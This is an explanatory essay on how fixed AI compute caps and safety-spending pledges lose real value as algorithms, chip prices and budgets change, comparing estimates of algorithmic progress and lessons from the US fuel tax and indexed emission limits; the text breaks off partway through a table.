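# Designing long-term AI compute caps and safety-spending commitments that keep their real value

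## What compute caps and safety pledges promise, and how their real value changes

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation a developer may use on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A safety-spending commitment is a promise to put money, staff or computing power into making such systems less dangerous. Governments and companies can make either kind, and both are expressed as a number, such as a count of operations, a dollar amount or a percentage. The number stays fixed while the chips, methods, salaries and budgets around it change, sometimes several-fold in a year. A cap that keeps a dangerous capability out of reach today may therefore permit it in five years, even if the wording is unchanged.

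### Counting computation

Compute caps are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled. Suppose one chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Ten thousand such chips perform 10^19 per second, so at full speed they need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

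Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, the stage when a model learns from data. Lawmakers care about it because models with more training compute make fewer prediction errors, in a fairly regular pattern, and can generally do more, though that improvement is much less regular. Outsiders can also check it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. A regulator can detect, count and withhold chips.

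A model's measured training compute depends on which stages are counted. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. The European Union's AI Act also counts later steps such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many improvements made after pre-training help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some help more than a twentyfold increase would. Two laws with the same compute cap can therefore differ in strictness from the start if they count different stages.

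### Caps, thresholds and pledges

A cap forbids computing above a stated amount. Caps are more common in proposals than in law. One proposal would bar all development above a high ceiling, with exceptions for cases such as a multinational consortium working on AI safety. A compute threshold lets developers exceed the stated amount but imposes duties when they do, such as reporting and testing. The EU's AI Act works this way. It presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP and lets the European Commission change that figure. A spending pledge obliges someone to supply something, without limiting AI development. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people.

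Caps and thresholds often use similar numbers, but a number set too low does more harm in a cap. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends thresholds as a first filter that identifies models for closer review, and that review determines what happens next. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests. A cap includes no such review unless its drafters add one, so it also blocks harmless projects above the limit. Both miss a dangerous model that needs less compute than the number set in law.

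### A tax that has stood still since 1993

Economists distinguish a sum's nominal value, the number as written, from its real value, what it can buy. The US federal gasoline tax, for example, has had the same nominal value, 18.4 cents a gallon, since 1993. Of this, 18.3 cents go to the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for roads and public transport.

How much value the tax has lost depends on the price index used. *The Highway Trust Fund's Highway Account* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) puts the loss between fiscal years 1993 and 2023 at about 73%, using a price index for government investment. Using the consumer price index, it puts the loss at about 53%, because the 18.3 cents charged in 2023 were worth 8.63 cents in 1993 money.

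The newest figures are higher. Consumer Reports' *Funding the Road Ahead* (2026) joined two government indices of highway construction costs end to end and arrived at a 77% loss from 1993 to 2025. It then added something that no price index captures. The average vehicle now burns about 15% less fuel per mile, and electric vehicles, which pay no gasoline tax, take away roughly another 2%. Multiplying what remains after each loss gives 0.23 × 0.85 × 0.98, or about 0.19, so the tax on a mile of driving buys 81% less road than it did. (That is per mile. Americans also drive more miles in total than they did in 1993, which offsets some of the loss to the fund.)

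A fixed commitment can shrink in two ways. With a gas tax set in cents per gallon, each cent comes to buy less, and cars use fewer gallons per mile, so the tax collects less for each mile driven. The *Gas Tax Purchasing Power Calculator* from ITEP, a US tax research institute, separates these two effects. A pledge to spend a share of a budget on AI safety faces both problems too, because the price of safety work may rise, and the budget may shrink or move somewhere the pledge doesn't reach.

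### Protective value and real burden

The 53% and 73% figures are both correct, because they measure different things. The consumer index is a sensible measure of what the tax costs drivers, who would otherwise spend the money on consumer goods. By that measure, the tax on a gallon has fallen by 53%. A highway department spends the revenue on asphalt, machinery and labour, so an index closer to construction is a better measure of how much road the tax pays for, which has fallen by 73%.

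AI commitments also need their protective value separated from their real burden. Protective value is what a commitment achieves for safety, either by keeping capability out of reach or by paying for safety work. Real burden is what the party bound by the commitment gives up in money, capability or position. Both fell with the fuel tax, at different speeds, but with a fixed compute cap they can move in opposite directions, as a little algebra shows.

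Take a cap of C FLOP on any single training run. Suppose that algorithms improve by a factor a each year, meaning that the compute needed for a given capability falls to 1/a of what it was. After t years, a run exactly at the limit produces what would have taken

C × a^t

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a each year, then after t years a developer who stays within a fixed cap of C FLOP can train a model that would have needed C × a^t FLOP with first-year methods. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP and an a of 3, that is about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP after five years, or 243 times the cap, even if every developer has complied.

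Now look at it from the developer's side. With a budget of B dollars for a run and a price of p dollars per FLOP, the developer could run B/p FLOP. It may run only C. The ratio between the two,

B / (p × C),

is a rough measure of how tightly the cap binds. Say the developer could just afford a run at the limit when the cap began, so that the ratio was 1. If the price of a FLOP halves every two years and the budget stays the same, the ratio is 5.7 after five years. If the budget has also grown tenfold, it is 57. The term a appears nowhere in this second expression, and neither B nor p appears in the first. Better algorithms weaken the protection while cheaper hardware and bigger budgets tighten the constraint, and all of them can happen at once.

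The split is slightly less clean in practice. Cheaper hardware also weakens protection somewhat, because more developers can afford a training run right at the limit. Better algorithms also ease the burden somewhat, because a developer under a cap gets better models too. But it still falls behind any rival outside the cap, and its complaints will probably be about that gap.

A fixed threshold drifts in a similar way, except that its burden spreads to more parties over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts only two models that had used more than 10^23 FLOP in training in 2017, and over 200 by the time of the article. A reporting duty at that level would have applied to two projects at first and later to a whole industry, and the regulator would have had a hundred times as many reports to read.

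A fixed cap is politically awkward because developers complain more in the same years that the safety case for a lower cap grows stronger. The fuel tax suggests that people react to the price they pay rather than to a commitment's real value. The price of gasoline has tripled since 1993, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a gas tax holiday. There's a much bigger problem looming* (2026), so the tax is now a far smaller share of it. Yet in September 2026, with war pushing up gasoline prices, members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, tried and failed to force a vote on suspending federal fuel taxes, according to Roll Call's *Gas tax holiday bill on ice despite House rule fracas* (2026).

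### Wages and the size of the industry

Changes in algorithms and hardware prices cause most of the change in a compute cap's real value. For a safety-spending pledge, safety researchers' pay and the growth of the AI industry matter at least as much.

Suppose a company promises $100 million a year for safety research when one researcher costs $1 million a year, including equipment and overheads. The pledge pays for 100 people. If the cost per person rises by 10% a year, it pays for only 39 after ten years. If the company's revenue has meanwhile grown from $1 billion to $50 billion, the pledge has fallen from 10% of revenue to 0.2%. Both its protective value and its real burden have fallen. This failure is likely to draw less attention than the cap's, because the company has no reason to complain and can truthfully say every year that it has kept its pledge.

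The amount of safety work also increases as the industry grows. More models, with more users and broader capabilities, need more testing, so a sum that covered the field when it was small may later pay for only a small part of the work. Cheaper computing helps here, because the part of the $100 million spent on experiments buys more FLOP each year. But it may not leave safety researchers better off, because the systems they study have probably grown too.

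A pledge set as a percentage avoids some of this. If the company had promised 10% of revenue, the sum would have risen to $5 billion without renegotiation. The pledge's value then depends on the base, which is the quantity the percentage is taken from, and on who decides what the base includes.

### Why ten years is a long time

These changes would matter little for a one-year commitment, but over longer periods they compound, and people are known to be bad at estimating the result. The table shows the cumulative effect of several constant yearly rates.

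| Yearly change | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (roughly what a 73% loss in 30 years implies for the fuel tax) | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Doubling every two years | 5.7 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| Doubling every nine months | about 100 times | about 10,000 times | about 100 million times |
| Factor of 3 a year | 243 times | 59,049 times | about 3.5 billion times |

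The third row is based on research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At a factor of 3 a year, a compute cap loses the same proportion of its value in about fourteen months as the fuel tax lost in thirty years. The yearly rates in the last two rows are close, at about 2.5 and 3, but after ten years the results differ nearly sixfold, so a small error in the rate leads to a large error in the limit.

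The right-hand column is arithmetic, not a forecast. Trends like these eventually slow down, though experts have had trouble predicting when. The training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, and observers have long said that cost, chip supply and the difficulty of running so many processors together could stop that growth. A 2018 analysis put the end of the growth between 2022 and 2028. A repeat in 2022, with better data, moved the range to between 2030 and 2040. A treaty that used the first estimate would have needed amending within four years.

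### Three ways to respond

The drafters of a commitment can leave the number fixed, tie it to a formula that changes it automatically, or give some body the power to change it. The Highway Trust Fund has examples of all three. The fuel tax is a fixed number of cents per gallon. The fund also receives a 12% tax on sales of heavy trucks and trailers, which brings in more per vehicle as prices rise, without a new law. Congress can also raise the fuel tax, and has raised it from 3 cents in 1956 to 4 in 1959, 9 in 1982, 14 in 1990 and the present rate in 1993.

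Later proposals for an increase all failed, and since 2008 Congress has instead moved more than $275 billion of general tax money into the fund. A power to adjust helps only if those who hold it are willing to use it. Much of the advice on compute nevertheless relies on this third route. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodic review of the technologies under control, and *Training Compute Thresholds* advises regulators to update their figures as the technology and the market develop.

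Everybody knows what a fixed number is, and it can't be manipulated. It suits a commitment that should last only a few years, or one whose makers are content to let its real value fade. A formula avoids repeated votes but needs an index, a published measure for the number to follow. The gap between 53% and 73% shows how much the choice of index matters. For road funding, Consumer Reports would combine the two active methods, with fees that follow construction costs automatically and regular reviews as well.

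The choice of formula determines whether a compute cap rises or falls over time. If the cap again starts at 10^26 FLOP and algorithms improve threefold a year, it has to fall to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years to keep the same capability out of reach. This capability-constant limit preserves protective value. A frontier-relative limit, which stays at a set fraction of the largest training runs, comes closer to preserving the real burden. If those runs grow fourfold a year, that limit rises to about 10^29 FLOP over the same five years. Each formula keeps the cap's "real value" in one sense of the phrase, but the resulting limits differ by a factor of about 250,000.

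## How a fixed compute cap changes in effect over time

After t years, a fixed cap of C FLOP is worth C × a^t first-year FLOP, where a is the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. To keep the same capability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the cap to

C / a^t

Because t is an exponent, the growth rate a matters more than the initial cap. Setting the initial cap ten times lower adds about two years of protection if a is 3, but only ten months if a is 16.

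A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a good worked example because it has been proposed in a draft treaty that would ban larger training runs. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model fairly close to the frontier, took about four times the cap. MIRI imagined that the treaty would take effect one or two years later, and expected 10^24 FLOP to produce more capable models by then. The table shows how much more compute the cap would be worth for three values of a taken from published estimates.

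| Yearly factor a | Quantity | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | What the fixed cap is worth in first-year FLOP | 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^28 |
| 3 | Cap needed for constant protection | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| 6 | What the fixed cap is worth in first-year FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^31 |
| 6 | Cap needed for constant protection | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
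| 16 | What the fixed cap is worth in first-year FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^36 |
| 16 | Cap needed for constant protection | 3.9 × 10^21 | 9.5 × 10^17 | 9.1 × 10^11 |

The bottom right-hand figure, 9.1 × 10^11 FLOP, is absurdly low. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs that much computation in about a thousandth of a second, and nobody will train a near-frontier model in that time. A rate of 16 therefore can't last ten years. But it could easily last two, and by then the cap needed at a = 16 is already 28 times lower than at a = 3.

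### How researchers estimate the rate

The best-known estimate, about 3 a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error L from its number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside it) and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" represents a model's error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, E is the error that remains however large both become, and the other letters are constants. To represent progress, it replaces N with N × e^(gt) and D with D × e^(ht), where t is time in years, so that each parameter and each piece of data counts for more as the years pass. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given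 error falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. For language models from 2012 to 2023, that factor was about 2.8, which means the compute needed halved about every eight months.

This method assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. Epoch AI, the research institute where some of that work was done, now concedes that this is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses updated data and reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for the estimate. It also reports an objection from the economist Parker Whitfill that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

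A newer estimate replaces prediction error with test results. Any single benchmark, or standard test, is useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then related a model's capability S to its training compute F:

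S = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among leading models, Δb was 0.297 and k was 0.168, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 in a year.

The estimate of k is weak because it comes from only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The central estimate is 4, 5 or 20 a year, depending on the generation, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no drift, to 50.

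In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher takes a more direct approach. He picked a score on an index of ten benchmarks and found each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. He drew a trend line through those models, then did the same for other scores. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year. When he averaged the lines, giving more weight to those he trusted most, the factor was about 60 a year.

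Some of these lines are based on two or three models, and their slopes range from 2 to almost 30,000 a year. A critic commenting on Scher's post suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic accepted this but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. Scher's best guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

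The estimated compute savings from a new algorithm also depend on the test score chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why, using earlier work on image recognition. An old algorithm needs only a little more compute to reach an easy target, so the new algorithm seems to save little. But the old algorithm might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to the new one.

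### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has it. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve each year from better algorithms if training compute stayed the same.

Catching up is probably faster. Later developers know that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the first team got there. They can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual count of a model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency.

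Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher included them because developers will normally use whatever models exist. Scher's choice seems right for a cap meant to keep an existing capability from spreading. In his example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which had appeared about seven and a half months earlier. The newer model used about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, roughly a tenth as much as the older one. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden the older model but allowed the newer one.

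Distillation can't lower the compute needed for capabilities that no model has yet. A cap below the current frontier, like MIRI's, would therefore probably weaken at the catch-up rate at first. Once models under the cap had matched the best existing ones, the weakening would slow towards the frontier rate, as long as nobody was still training models above the cap.

Estimates from 2026 have not narrowed the range much. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10x a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get about 2.5x, but gave most weight to the compute needed to run a model because he was studying how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic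 progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes a guess of about 4x from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 (median), 60 (weighted average) | 2–200 around his own guess of 20 |
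| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

The factor of 3 covers only pre-training and comes from data that end in 2023. Later evidence suggests a higher factor for a cap on capabilities that already exist. Even Scher's critic, who called his method unreliable, thought 3 was too low for catching up with existing capabilities.

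### Progress below a low cap

All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, they made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7 times.

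The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend holds up to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, an early Transformer would have a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and data, adds a factor of 3.7, and its benefit also grows with scale.

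Gundlach and colleagues can explain a total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. In very small runs, the total gain stays below 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

The slow rate applies to runs of around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, so it doesn't apply to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is at least a hundred million times higher. That cap is nearly 80 times the budget at which Gundlach and colleagues found the full gain of 3,360.

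Their results matter more for what happens once training runs stop growing. They describe a series of Transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. The 63% annual gain comes entirely from larger runs making better use of an old invention.

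Under a worldwide cap, runs at the limit would stay the same size, and this kind of progress would stop. The cap's effect would change only when somebody found a method that worked better at that size. Since Gundlach and colleagues find that a few large inventions account for most past gains, *a* might stay close to 1 for years and then jump. Rates measured while compute was growing fast would then overstate how fast the cap's effect changes. They also conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

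That conclusion extrapolates by several orders of magnitude from experiments that used at most about 10^18 FLOP. The team ran no experiments on training data and left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI suspects that better data explain much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The two Qwen models also fit badly with a slow drift, since that tenfold saving happened right around 10^24 FLOP. If a cap binds only some countries or companies, others can keep making discoveries with larger runs, and the capped developers can copy those discoveries.

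### Whether a cap slows its own drift

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a cap that limits their experiments might also slow the algorithmic progress that changes its effect. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, checked this against past discoveries. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many would have fitted under various caps.

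Most of his examples needed surprisingly little compute. The original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model, though some of these needed a lot of hardware for a short time. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips.

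Losing half of the innovations would still make a difference. If all 36 had contributed equally on a logarithmic scale, it would have cut a yearly factor of 3 to the square root of 3, about 1.7, and the cap's drift over five years from a factor of 243 to about 16. But the contributions were far from equal. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer contributed by far the most of the innovations they studied, and it was also one of those that took little compute to develop.

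Barnett's count has errors in both directions, and nobody can tell from his data which is larger. The papers leave out failed experiments, the earlier work they built on, and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute than he counted. His count also omits closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose innovations may take more compute. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute and turn to ideas that need less of it.

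How much a cap slows research also depends on what it limits. Barnett considered limits on the total computing a researcher may do in a given period, or on the hardware they may own. A cap on single training runs probably slows research less than these limits would, because a laboratory could still run a thousand small experiments.

The effect of a fixed cap could grow over time. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Gundlach and colleagues add that some of the best ideas may look unimpressive until someone tries them at a large scale, which a cap would prevent.

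MIRI doesn't rely on this effect, and its treaty would restrict the research itself. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

### Cheaper chips

The faster chips get cheaper, the more developers can afford a run at the limit. Using Epoch AI data from 2024, Barnett (2025) estimates that computing speed per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, MIRI's million-dollar run would cost about $270,000 after five years and $73,000 after ten.

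Better algorithms have a much larger effect than cheaper chips. If a is 3, they cut the cost of reproducing a first-year capability by a factor of 243 in five years, and cheaper hardware cuts it by a further 3.7. Together they bring a million dollars down to about $1,100. (In tiny training runs the order may be reversed. Gundlach and colleagues put algorithmic gains at 10^16 FLOP at perhaps 20 times over about a decade, against 32 times for hardware under Moore's law, the old rule that chips double in power every two years.)

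Longer training runs are also easier to detect. MIRI calculates that a group with 16 H100 chips, the size at which its treaty would start monitoring, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and might get caught. Five years later, at a = 3, the same group could reproduce the capability from that run in three days. At a = 16, it could do so after only two years. Eventually, even ordinary computers might be enough to reproduce it.

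Rivals outside the cap would meanwhile pull ahead quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use about 3,000 times as much compute after five years.

### Gains that a training cap may not count

Improvements in post-training, the stages after pre-training, can help a model as much as several times more training compute would. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to about 10 times more training compute on some science and mathematics tests. A single gain of that size weakens a cap about as much as two years of drift at a = 3. Few developers publish how much compute their post-training takes, so nobody has a reliable yearly rate for these gains.

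MIRI's treaty would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. The limit would also apply to models trained before the treaty, which people could keep using even if the models exceeded the main cap. Without it, developers could keep improving those models with unlimited post-training.

Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use. The newer Qwen model beat the older one only after post-training had trained it to reason; their base versions were about equally good. The newer model also takes more compute to run because it writes much longer answers. A cap on training compute reflects the savings in training but not the extra compute used each time someone runs the model.

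Scher and his critic disagree about whether that extra cost offers any protection. Scher thinks it offers little, because criminals and hostile states can easily afford it. He points to a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 per success. His critic replied that the cost of running models does matter for the hardest tasks they can do today. Even if it does matter, that cost is falling. According to Tadepalli's main source, the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year, not counting any fall in chip prices.

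MIRI's plan would let people keep running existing models freely, because it assumes that they aren't catastrophically dangerous. *The Closing Window* warns that if longer reasoning made them that dangerous, governments might have to monitor their use too. Monitoring would be easier if dangerous amounts of reasoning needed large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching, but much harder if a few chips were enough.

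## How to judge whether an index is worth using

If the drafters of a compute cap knew that algorithms would improve exactly threefold every year, they would not need an index. They could write a schedule of falling limits into the agreement, with 10^26 FLOP for the first year, 3.3 × 10^25 for the second, 1.1 × 10^25 for the third and so on. But if that forecast is wrong and algorithms improve fourfold a year, the scheduled cap will be (4/3)^5, or about 4.2, times too high after five years.

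An index can help only with that factor of 4.2. Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song show why in *Absolute versus Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control*, using national limits on carbon dioxide. A country can set its limit in tonnes, or it can set an "intensity" limit in tonnes per dollar of gross domestic product (GDP), so that the allowed tonnage rises and falls with the economy. If the country expects a GDP of Y and wants to emit at most Q tonnes, it can set the intensity at Q/Y. Both limits then allow Q tonnes if GDP turns out as expected, and they differ only if the forecast was wrong.

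So the index has to predict the target's departures from what people expected. Showing that the two have risen together for twenty years isn't enough, because both may simply be growing, and a schedule can account for growth.

### When a fully indexed limit beats a fixed one

*Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008), a paper in environmental economics, gives the best-known test. It compares the actual limit with an ideal one, which the regulator would choose after learning what compliance costs. The regulator has to commit before then, so the actual limit will miss the ideal. In the paper's model, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the two, so the better rule is the one with the smaller average squared gap.

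Let u be the percentage by which the ideal limit turns out higher or lower than expected, and z the same percentage for the index. Write σ_u and σ_z for their standard deviations (the typical size of each surprise) and ρ for the correlation between them. A fixed limit misses by u, so its error variance is

σ_u²

A fully indexed limit moves by z when it should have moved by u. It misses by z − u, and its error variance is

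σ_z² + σ_u² − 2ρσ_uσ_z

The indexed limit wins if σ_z² is smaller than 2ρσ_uσ_z. With a positive correlation, that means

σ_z / (ρ × σ_u) < 2

Full indexing helps only if the variability of the index, divided by the variability of the ideal limit and then by the correlation between index and limit, is below about 2.

Suppose, for example, that the ideal limit has a variability of 1.0, the index has a variability of 1.5, and their correlation is 0.6. (One unit could stand for 10%.) The ratio is 1.5 / (0.6 × 1.0) = 2.5, so the index fails. A fixed limit has an error variance of 1.00, and full indexing raises it to 2.25 + 1.00 − 1.80 = 1.45. The index contains information about the ideal limit, but it varies so much that following it fully produces more error than ignoring it.

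The critical value is only about 2. Newell and Pizer's approximation suits cases where the ideal limit varies by less than roughly 10% of its average, and the critical value rises a little above 2 when the limit varies more. Surprises in AI can be severalfold. The same algebra works if u and z are logarithms, but only if setting a cap at twice the right level is exactly as bad as setting it at half that level, which seems doubtful for a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe.

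### Following the index part of the way

A limit doesn't have to follow its index fully. Suppose it moves by only a fraction h of each surprise in the index. The error variance becomes

h²σ_z² + σ_u² − 2hρσ_uσ_z

and it is smallest when h = ρσ_u/σ_z. This is Newell and Pizer's ratio turned upside down, so a ratio of 2.5 means the limit should follow 1/2.5, or 0.4, of each surprise. In the example, partial indexing at 0.4 brings the error variance down to 0.64, well below the fixed limit's 1.00.

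This also explains why full indexing stops helping at a ratio of 2. The best fraction is then one half, so full indexing adjusts by twice the right amount and overshoots by as much as a fixed limit undershoots. Sue Wing and colleagues calculate that a share of 1 − ρ² of the original variance remains at the best fraction. With a correlation of 0.6, no choice of h can reduce the variance below 64% of its original level.

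Drafters can only estimate the correlation, though. The table keeps the other invented numbers and varies it.

| Fraction of each surprise followed | Error variance if correlation is 0.3 | If it is 0.6 | If it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed limit) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 1 (full indexing) | 2.35 | 1.45 | 0.55 |

A drafter who indexes at 0.4, believing the correlation is 0.6, neither gains nor loses if it is really 0.3. Overestimating the correlation does much more harm under full indexing.

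A compute cap could combine a schedule with partial indexing:

cap = scheduled cap × (actual index / expected index)^h

Suppose the index tracks the compute needed for a given capability. The schedule is based on a forecast that the index will fall to a third of its starting value in the first year, but it falls to a quarter, which is 0.75 times the forecast level. If the starting cap is 10^26 FLOP, the next year's cap is 3.3 × 10^25 under the schedule alone, 2.5 × 10^25 with full indexing, and about 3.0 × 10^25 with an h of 0.4.

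In theory, the best rule like this is never worse than a fixed limit, but Newell and Pizer know of few if any in practice. Regulators usually make the limit strictly proportional to the index, as the United States did when it phased lead out of gasoline with a limit in grams per gallon. In *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty*, Kellogg studies fuel-economy standards that vary with a car's attributes. Some adjustment can always beat a flat standard in his model, but he finds that the best amount is probably small compared with the amount in current policy.

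### Emission limits tied to GDP

Newell and Pizer applied their condition to carbon dioxide limits indexed to GDP in 19 high-emitting countries. The correlation between surprises in GDP and surprises in emissions ranged from 0.01 to 0.74, and the ratio ranged from 0.9 in South Korea to 4.0 in Japan. The ratio was below 2 in nine countries, including the United States (1.1) and China (1.4), and above 2 in the other ten, including India (2.6), the United Kingdom (2.7) and France (3.9).

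Those figures apply to a mild limit, close to what a country would have emitted anyway. For a stricter limit, the ratio shrinks in proportion, because a limit at half the usual emissions also swings by only half as many tonnes when GDP surprises everyone. At a 30% cut, 15 of the 19 countries would be below 2, while Japan would need a cut of more than 50%. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards, but its formula and the note to its table agree.)

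Sue Wing and colleagues got a more favourable result from historical data on 14 countries at three dates. The data clearly favoured an intensity limit in 31 of the 42 cases and a fixed limit in six. They then looked at how the US government's forecasts for the year 2000 had changed over time, which is closer to measuring surprises. These revisions clearly favoured full indexing for only two of seven economies, the former Soviet Union and the OECD's European members. Emissions and GDP often grow together, so the raw figures correlate strongly, but the forecast revisions correlated only weakly except in China.

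Jotzo and Pezzey, in *Optimal intensity targets for emissions trading under uncertainty*, also find that no single degree of indexing suits every country. In their simulations, most developing countries should index partially, but some advanced ones should adjust their targets by more than the change in GDP. One-to-one indexing also improves the overall outcome, but by less than indexing tailored to each country, and not in every case.

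### What the critics say

*Revisiting the Case for Intensity Targets* (Marschinski and Edenhofer, 2010) argues that the gains are too modest and uncertain to justify the complexity. It measures uncertainty by the standard deviation, which makes the benefit look smaller than the variance does. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation by 13% at best, 0.6 by 20%, and 0.75 by 34%. In the example above, the fall in variance from 1.00 to 0.64 is a 20% reduction in standard deviation.

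They also ask what would have happened if China, India and Russia had promised in 2000 to keep their 2010 emissions at or below the level forecast in 1999. They use a 2009 estimate of 2010 emissions as the outcome.

| Country | Forecast of emissions | Forecast of GDP | Result with a fixed limit | Result with a limit indexed to GDP |
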